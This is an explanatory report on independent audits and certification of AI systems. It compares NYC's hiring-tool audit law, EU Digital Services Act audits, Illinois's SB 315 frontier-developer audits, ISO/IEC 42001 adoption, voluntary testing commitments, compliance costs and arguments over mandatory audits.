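In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Some of the 17 may prove lawful, but the difference suggests that the city's checks were superficial. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted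 the city's technology office.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's team made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the department responsible. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Rejected applicants also seldom know that software scored them, let alone that an audit was faulty. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

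The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better record-keeping and closer review of audits with help from the technology office. It also promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller's team had identified. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

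Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement if the city keeps these promises. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement. The City Council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither the promises nor the study would add a pass mark or stop employers from deciding for themselves whether they need an audit.

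### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act covers much more than AI, but its duties extend to the algorithms that recommend posts, videos and products. The European Commission designates which services must be audited, so a missing report is easy to notice. For example, Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published audits by December 2025.

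Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act bars conflicts of interest, requires technical expertise and limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform, as Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting*. The platform must give the auditor access to the necessary data and premises. The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on each duty and on the platform as a whole. An auditor who cannot reach an opinion must explain why.

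The audit firm KPMG compared the results of the first two rounds in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| No overall opinion | 11% | 9% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
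| Opinions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion and gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive overall opinion with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Auditors can therefore give negative opinions to platforms they depend on for fees. But only 6 per cent of opinions on individual duties were negative, so a negative overall opinion may reflect just a few failures.

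Auditors found the most failures where the law is specific. When a user reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell the user what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43 per cent of the audits were negative on this requirement. None was negative on the rules about recommendation algorithms, although KPMG noted that platforms still explained too little about how these algorithms weigh factors.

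The Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. In the first round of audits, most of the auditors' opinions on these duties were positive, often with comments, and only X received any negative ones. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) explains that auditors mainly checked whether a platform had documented a process, linked its risks to countermeasures and kept its paperwork in order. A platform could pass this check with a countermeasure that does not work.

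Auditors also had no common criteria for judging compliance. Some of the first reports used benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). ISO/IEC 42001 similarly lets a company choose its own test criteria. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' reports on one duty, letting influencers label paid content, and found that they documented compliance in very different ways. KPMG found that some reports did not consistently state how the auditor had tested each duty.

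Year-to-year changes are therefore hard to interpret. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024 but had the highest share of negative opinions in 2025. The percentages alone do not show whether Wikipedia complied less or its auditor was stricter.

Auditors drew different conclusions from similar circumstances. In 2025, X's auditor gave only positive opinions on individual duties, some with comments, but a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's many ongoing investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. In the first round, auditors had also declined to give four opinions on systemic risk at companies under investigation. As a result, audits tell the public least about some of the platforms of greatest concern to regulators.

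In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for shortcomings in advertising transparency and for misleading users with its verification badges, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The fine and the audit may have covered different periods, so the fine does not prove that X's auditor was wrong. But a reader of only the auditor's opinions on individual duties would have had little warning of the fine.

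The Commission can investigate platforms without relying on the audits. By the second round of audits, it had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. It can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Zornetta concludes that the audits found real gaps in what platforms disclose, but that platform auditing still lacks the established methods of financial auditing.

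### Illinois's SB 315

The audits in New York City and the EU cover hiring software and online platforms, not the companies that build the most capable AI models. Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of those companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, in July 2026, after the Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

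The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An AI company can't avoid these thresholds by describing its decisions differently, whereas a New York employer can avoid an audit by giving a tool's score less weight. But outsiders can't easily measure the computing power used in training, and a developer that learns to train equally capable models with less of it could stay below the computing threshold.

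From January 2027, companies above both thresholds must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of companies that have filed. Once the audit requirement begins, anyone will be able to check whether a listed company has posted an audit, but a company that should have filed and didn't would be harder to spot.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.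 The definition probably doesn't cover an AI system that leaves allergies out of patient records, however often it does so.

The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements, which include following its own framework. Suppose the framework commits the developer to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to delay release if the score passes a certain level. The auditor would check whether the developer ran the test and delayed release if the score required it. But the developer sets the level, and the law does not require the auditor to decide whether it is low enough. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, describe any material departures from the requirements and recommend improvements.

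One of the requirements could lead auditors to check more than procedures. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company announces that its model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, an auditor would have grounds to examine the evidence for that claim. The law does not specify how thorough that examination must be. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but auditors of frontier AI have yet to agree on detailed criteria, so an audit might range from a few weeks of reading documents to months of sampling records and repeating tests.

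The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety, but needs no licence. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

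Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, which would help readers compare audits. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state Attorney General and the emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The law requires the agency to review reports of serious safety incidents but does not require any official to review the audits.

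The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first passes both thresholds if that is later. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers postponed the start from 2027 and clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audits and the protection of company secrets. These amendments responded partly to concerns from Anthropic, which the law is likely to cover, and from the agency that has to administer it. The extra year gives auditors time to develop methods and hire staff, but no one will know how well the law works until 2028 at the earliest.

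The penalties are small. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for larger companies. The Digital Services Act's limit of 6 per cent would be $30 million for the same $500 million company. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so a developer could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. But it would risk bad publicity and higher fines later, which probably matter more to a company that sells to banks and governments. Only the Attorney General can enforce the penalties, and the law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

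### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act apply to the same kind of developer as the Illinois law. The three laws share their main definitions, thresholds and structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit. A developer in California that publishes its framework and then ignores part of it might be caught through an incident, a whistleblower or an official inquiry, while in Illinois an auditor will also check for such lapses every year.

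Some of SB 53's supporters see it as a first step. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to set detailed rules now, so they should start by requiring companies to produce evidence about risks and giving government bodies the means to check it. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. California's SB 813 may help by designating qualified auditors, but it does not require frontier developers to hire one.

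The three states' different approaches will allow a rough comparison. If auditors in Illinois find that a developer departed from its framework in ways it did not disclose in California, that would be evidence that disclosure alone is not enough. The comparison will be imperfect because the same companies operate in all three states and will probably follow the strictest law everywhere.

### Coverage, pass marks and checks on the reports

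The three laws that require audits differ most in who decides whether they apply, what counts as passing and who checks the auditors' work:

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides coverage | Each employer | The European Commission, based on user numbers | Each developer at first, using fixed thresholds |
| Pass mark | None | Compliance with the Act, sometimes judged by the platform's own benchmarks | Substantial compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
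| Who checks the reports | The city, mainly after complaints | The Commission, which also runs its own investigations | No official is required to |

Coverage is the easiest problem to solve. Wright and colleagues suggest that New York City could define coverage by a tool's purpose, so that any program that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer gives it. Their count of 18 reports would then have been much more informative, because investigators could have compared it with the number of employers using such programs.

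New York sets no pass mark, so employers can publish poor results and keep using the audited tools, though the risk of a lawsuit encourages them to publish nothing. But a pass mark gives companies and their auditors a reason to cheat, as the false pollution readings in Gujarat showed, so it is useful only if somebody checks the reports.

SB 315 sets a weak standard for passing an audit and does not require anyone to repeat the auditor's checks, so a lenient auditor could approve a developer with little risk of exposure. Because few companies are large enough to need an audit, the state could guard against this by having a second team repeat part of every audit. The legislature would probably first have to give that team access to the developers' confidential records.

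## How widely companies adopt these measures, and why

Laws now require audits of some hiring software and the largest online platforms, and from 2028 Illinois will require them of the biggest AI developers within its jurisdiction. Other companies can choose whether to let outsiders check their AI, and few companies have obtained certification.

### Counting certificates

About 350 organisations worldwide held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in mid-2026, according to NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026). NovelVista sells courses for auditors and took the figure from unofficial industry lists. In October the technology company Aventra put the number at "fewer than 400" in a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz, *Among the Giants* (2026). Both figures may well come from the same lists, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Such lists can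 miss companies that never announce a certificate and include certificates from unaccredited certifiers. One company may also hold several certificates for different products.

The first official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates appeared in October 2026, when the ISO Survey, a yearly count of management-system certificates, included the standard in its 2025 edition (Global ACI, *ISO Survey 2025*, 2026). The survey covers only accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025, so it leaves out certificates issued in 2026. For the end of 2025, it is a better source than the unofficial lists.

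Even official certificate counts need careful reading. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows 837,978 certificates for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, in 2023 and 1,474,118 in 2024. Most of the rise probably reflects a change in which certifiers' data reached the survey, since companies almost certainly did not earn 636,000 more certificates in one year.

By the end of 2025, ISO 9001 had 1,611,729 certificates, or roughly 4,600 for every certificate on the unofficial AI lists. A fairer comparison is ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, which had 96,709 certificates at the end of 2024, about 280 times as many as ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. But companies have been able to adopt ISO/IEC 27001 since 2005, while accredited certification for ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024 and 2025. That is why *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language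 models, calls the evidence on adoption thin. The low number so far reflects how new the standard is and isn't evidence that companies have rejected it.

A shortage of certifiers may also slow adoption. In September 2026 an Australian firm became one of only four certifiers accredited for the standard by JASANZ, the accreditor for Australia and New Zealand, according to techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026). A company in Sydney could still hire a certifier accredited by a body in Europe, the United States or elsewhere.

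### Why surveys give much higher figures

In October 2025 BSI, the British certifier, published a survey in which 26 per cent of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, as ITWeb reported. Even 26 per cent of just 10,000 companies would be 2,600, more than seven times the number of certificates on the unofficial worldwide lists.

Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. A company that "take[s] steps to align" may have only bought the standard and asked a lawyer to read it, may be two years into preparing for an audit, or may have put every control into practice but seen no reason to pay a certifier. The survey groups these companies together, and nobody checked their answers. Business leaders also have a reason to give the more responsible-sounding answer, and BSI, which sells certification, has a reason to publicise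 strong demand.

A buyer should treat a supplier's statement that it "follows" ISO/IEC 42001 as a first-party claim, and could ask for the statement of applicability and the latest internal audit. A supplier that has done the work can produce both within a day.

### Certificates at the largest developers

CEPA, a think tank on European and American policy, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's place on the list is doubtful because the company's own 2026 table of product audits does not include the standard. Either the certificate is newer than the table or CEPA is mistaken. Meta, xAI and the large Chinese developers are not on CEPA's list, which may be incomplete.

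CEPA adds that the biggest companies have certified only parts of their AI operations. Amazon's certificate, for instance, covers four AWS services (Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe), according to AWS News Feed (2026). Its certifier found no problems at the first surveillance audit in November 2025.

### Promises of outside testing

Certificates provide little information about the most capable models. Developers of these models have instead made public promises about testing. In 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Nine others joined later. The promise did not specify what the experts would test, how long they would have or whether anyone would publish the results.

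In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments, based only on what each had made public. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores do not prove that companies broke their commitments, but they do show that outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept them two years after the first ones signed.

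The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific about documentation but weaker on outside testing. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing those risks. A company could therefore keep the second promise by stating that no outsiders take part. Twenty companies eventually signed. The deadline for publishing the frameworks was February 2025, and by the end of that year METR, a non-profit evaluator, had found published frameworks from twelve companies.

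The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or lower. The grades combine many subjects and partly reflect the reviewers' views on what safety requires, so the gap between the top three companies and the rest is more informative than any one grade.

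*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives developers' own account of their practice. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper describes approaches "used or considered" by the Forum's members, so a reader can't tell which company uses which approach, or whether any company uses all of them.

The Forum also uses "third-party assessment" broadly. The term covers outsiders who repeat a developer's tests, review the tests' design or apply their own methods, such as trying to break a model's safeguards. Repeating a test can expose a coding error, a biased scoring method or a result that changes when the prompt is reworded slightly. The term also covers specialists a developer brings in because its own staff lack the expertise or time. A biologist who writes test questions for a developer does useful work but doesn't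 check any of the developer's claims.

According to the Forum, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors look. It suggests that a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from a dangerous level of ability. But the developer normally makes the first judgement of how far the model is from that level, and that judgement is one of the things an outsider most needs to check.

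Brundage and colleagues add that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

A newer promise, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dates from 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because signatories can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate, researchers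 will find this promise as hard to score as the earlier ones.

### What persuades a company

Customers are probably the strongest influence on ordinary companies. A business that buys software often sends the supplier a long questionnaire about security and risk, and a certificate can answer part of it. If each questionnaire costs a supplier €4,000 in staff time and a certificate halves the work, the supplier saves €2,000 per customer. If certification costs €80,000 over three years, the supplier breaks even at 40 customers. A company that sells to hundreds of banks would certify quickly, while one that sells a phone app to the public would gain almost nothing. This is consistent with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies that sell to businesses disclosed far more than the others.

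Sellers can overstate what a certificate does. Aventra advertises that its certificate lets clients "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles". A hospital that did this when buying the chest X-ray software would skip the review where it could ask how many tumours the software misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a fictional certified company to illustrate how little a certificate proves about a particular system. CEPA accepts this limit but thinks the certificate still gives "nervous corporate customers" valuable evidence of outside scrutiny.

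Insurance could reward reliability more directly, because an insurer loses money when a client's system fails. If an unaudited company has a 4 per cent chance each year of a $5 million claim and an audited one has a 2 per cent chance, their expected claims are $200,000 and $100,000 a year. The insurer could then cut the audited company's premium by up to $100,000 a year, which might pay for a modest audit. But the insurer first has to learn that audits make this difference. With 100 clients of each kind, it would expect two claims a year from the audited group and four from the unaudited group. The audited group would still have at least as many claims as the unaudited group in about one year in four, by chance alone.

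In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists insurance prices that take audits into account among the policies he wants to encourage. AVERI is a research institute he co-founded to make audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". Its donors include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells certification and insurance and would profit if such pricing became common, though no donor provides most of AVERI's money. Insurance is a promising incentive, but there is little evidence so far that it works.

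Liability can encourage or discourage audits. Under California's SB 813, a company facing a lawsuit can show the court a favourable audit. An unfavourable audit could help the other side, especially if the company knew about a fault and didn't fix it, so some companies will prefer not to look for faults. New York employers who paid for bias audits and then declined to post them had a similar motive. Brundage proposes legal protection for auditors who make unwelcome findings, but this would not protect the company. A law that penalised unknown faults as heavily as known ones would give companies more reason to look for them.

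Regulation has the clearest effect when it is clear which companies it covers. Twenty-three online services published audits in 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act, whereas nobody had applied to Malta's voluntary AI certification scheme a year after it opened. The effect is less clear under New York's law, because companies can decide that a duty does not apply to them.

Laws also encourage certification indirectly. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system will have done much of the work for the European standards, although the certificate does not create a presumption that the company complies with the AI Act. CEPA expects companies to adopt both, using the international certificate to win customers and the European standards to satisfy regulators. Certifiers seem to expect the same. In late 2025 BSI was applying to become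 a notified body under the Act so that it could sell the two services together. Companies have less reason to hurry now that the Act's main duties have been postponed to December 2027.

Certification helps a company's reputation most while few companies have it. Aventra, for example, described itself as part of an "elite tier" of early adopters. Bad publicity seems to be a weak incentive for the largest developers. Far fewer companies agreed to report to the Transparency Index in 2025 than in 2024, even though its researchers score companies whether or not they cooperate.

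Outside scrutiny of a technology can increase quickly after a disaster. Brundage asked several AI systems to score how much scrutiny various technologies had received over time. It tended either to jump after an accident that killed many people or to rise slowly over decades. He warns against taking the details seriously because the exercise was informal and the scores were AI-generated. The PIP implants fit the pattern, though, since the EU introduced unannounced inspections only after the fraud.

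### When a certificate is a useful signal

All these incentives depend on buyers being able to learn something about a company from its certificate. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence's paper on why employers value degrees, shows that such a signal separates good senders from bad ones only if the good ones need less money or effort to send it.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of hidden quality, that a reliable AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and an unreliable one 40. If only reliable makers hold certificates, a certificate raises the price by 60. This can last only if

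cost to a reliable maker ≤ 60 < cost to an unreliable maker.

If certification costs the reliable maker 10 and the unreliable maker, which would have to rebuild its product to pass, 70, only the reliable maker applies, and buyers can trust the certificate. If it costs both makers 10, both apply. When half the certified systems are reliable, they are then worth 70 on average. Buyers would have paid the same without certificates, so every maker is 10 poorer.

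A management-system certificate only partly meets this condition. A badly run company has to build procedures that a well-run one already has, so certification costs it more, and buyers can infer something from a certificate about how a company is run. But writing a risk policy costs a company no more if its X-ray software misses 20 per cent of tumours than if it misses 5 per cent, so the certificate is a weak signal of how well the software works.

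A product test can do better, provided that makers can't keep retaking it. Suppose each attempt costs 10, and a reliable system passes 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 10 per cent. With unlimited attempts, a maker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is its system's chance of passing. The maker of the reliable system therefore pays about 11, while the maker of the unreliable one pays 100 to gain 60, so the test separates them. But if the unreliable system passes 25 per cent of the time, its maker pays 40 on average and profits by retrying until the system passes. A certifier could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing the failures.

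Cost can also make certification depend on a company's size instead of its quality, because audits take more time per employee at small companies. A small, careful company will go without a certificate if it costs more than the company can recover from its few customers, and buyers may mistake the missing certificate for a sign of poor quality.

### What compliance costs

The usual estimates of what the EU's AI Act will cost companies come from the impact assessment published with the European Commission's 2021 proposal. For an average high-risk system, which it assumed cost €170,000, the Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having compliance verified. Users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

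These figures rest on a study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study put the full cost of meeting the requirements at €29,277 per system:

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
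| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |

The total is about 17 per cent of the system's cost, and more than a third of that total is for robustness and accuracy, the part closest to reliability. The Commission's figure is lower because it treats oversight as a cost to users and assumes that developers already do some of the other work. That assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical software, which has to test its product anyway, but less so for a start-up that has never kept test records.

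The table omits the largest cost, which is the quality management system. The same study estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a company with one product, the system could therefore cost more than the product did. A company with ten products could spread the expense over all of them.

Critics and defenders of the Act have drawn different conclusions from these numbers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the Act, calculated in 2021 that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. CEPS researchers objected that many companies already have a quality management system and meet some of the requirements. Both sides were estimating the cost of standards that did not yet exist. Now that providers can buy and apply EN 18286, a survey of what they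 spend on it would be more useful than either calculation.

The Act offers small companies some relief, for instance by requiring notified bodies to reduce their fees in proportion to a company's size. Lower fees don't help much with most Annex III systems, because their providers assess their own compliance and pay no such fee. Their main expense is staff time. CEPA expects large companies to absorb the cost of following both the international and the European standards, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. Templates and shared testing facilities would probably save a small company more than a discount on fees.

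### Whether audits should be compulsory

Those who want to start with voluntary measures argue that the assessment methods are not ready. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few organisations can carry out rigorous assessments and that there are no technical standards for testing frontier models, so different assessors' results are hard to compare. A law requiring such tests now might lock in poor methods. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that "rigid, prescriptive regimes like the EU AI Act" struggle to keep up with the technology. Synthesia turned to international standards for structure instead.

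The objection about methods is sound, but the record of voluntary promises gives little reason to rely on them. Companies have promised outside testing since 2023, and the public still can't tell how much of it happens. The companies that refuse to take part may also be the ones that most need an audit.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory disclosure is "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. He also argues that disclosure holds developers to their safety commitments. A developer that has to publish its framework can't quietly abandon it, and the government doesn't have to decide which tests are best. Disclosure also costs little, and lawmakers can add an audit requirement later, as Illinois did to a law that otherwise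 resembles California's.

Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic supports this argument, since it revealed an important difference between the public and private versions of the company's report.

Brundage thinks it makes no sense for companies to check their own work, whether AI is an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. But he and his colleagues put more weight on incentives than on a general legal duty. He suggests, for example, that governments require audits of the AI they buy for health care and defence. He thinks requiring AI companies to get government approval before they release a system will "rarely if ever be the right approach".

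In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers, place evaluators inside those companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

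David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are meant to control. The charge is plausible because a rich company can afford fixed costs more easily than a newcomer can, and an established developer may welcome rules that keep competitors out. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown that September.

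The strength of the charge of regulatory capture depends on whom a law covers. Illinois's audit law has thresholds that exempt start-ups, and an audit would cost the companies above them only a tiny share of a year's sales. A waiting period would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The risk of capture is greater in details such as who may act as an evaluator and what counts as a much stronger model, because the large developers know most about these questions and would help to answer them. A company can favour a law out of self-interest and still be right about the risk it addresses, so lawmakers should judge each of these details separately.

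Requiring audits could also lower their quality. Brundage worries that auditors facing tight deadlines and keen to make money would produce "zillions of low-grade audits". AEF-1 is the first standard from a group of AI evaluators that includes AVERI. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one that would settle, for instance, when auditors may see information about how a company trains its models.

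He also wants an AI counterpart to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI board would pay more than government salaries to attract technical experts, and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, but it has not created a body to inspect their work.
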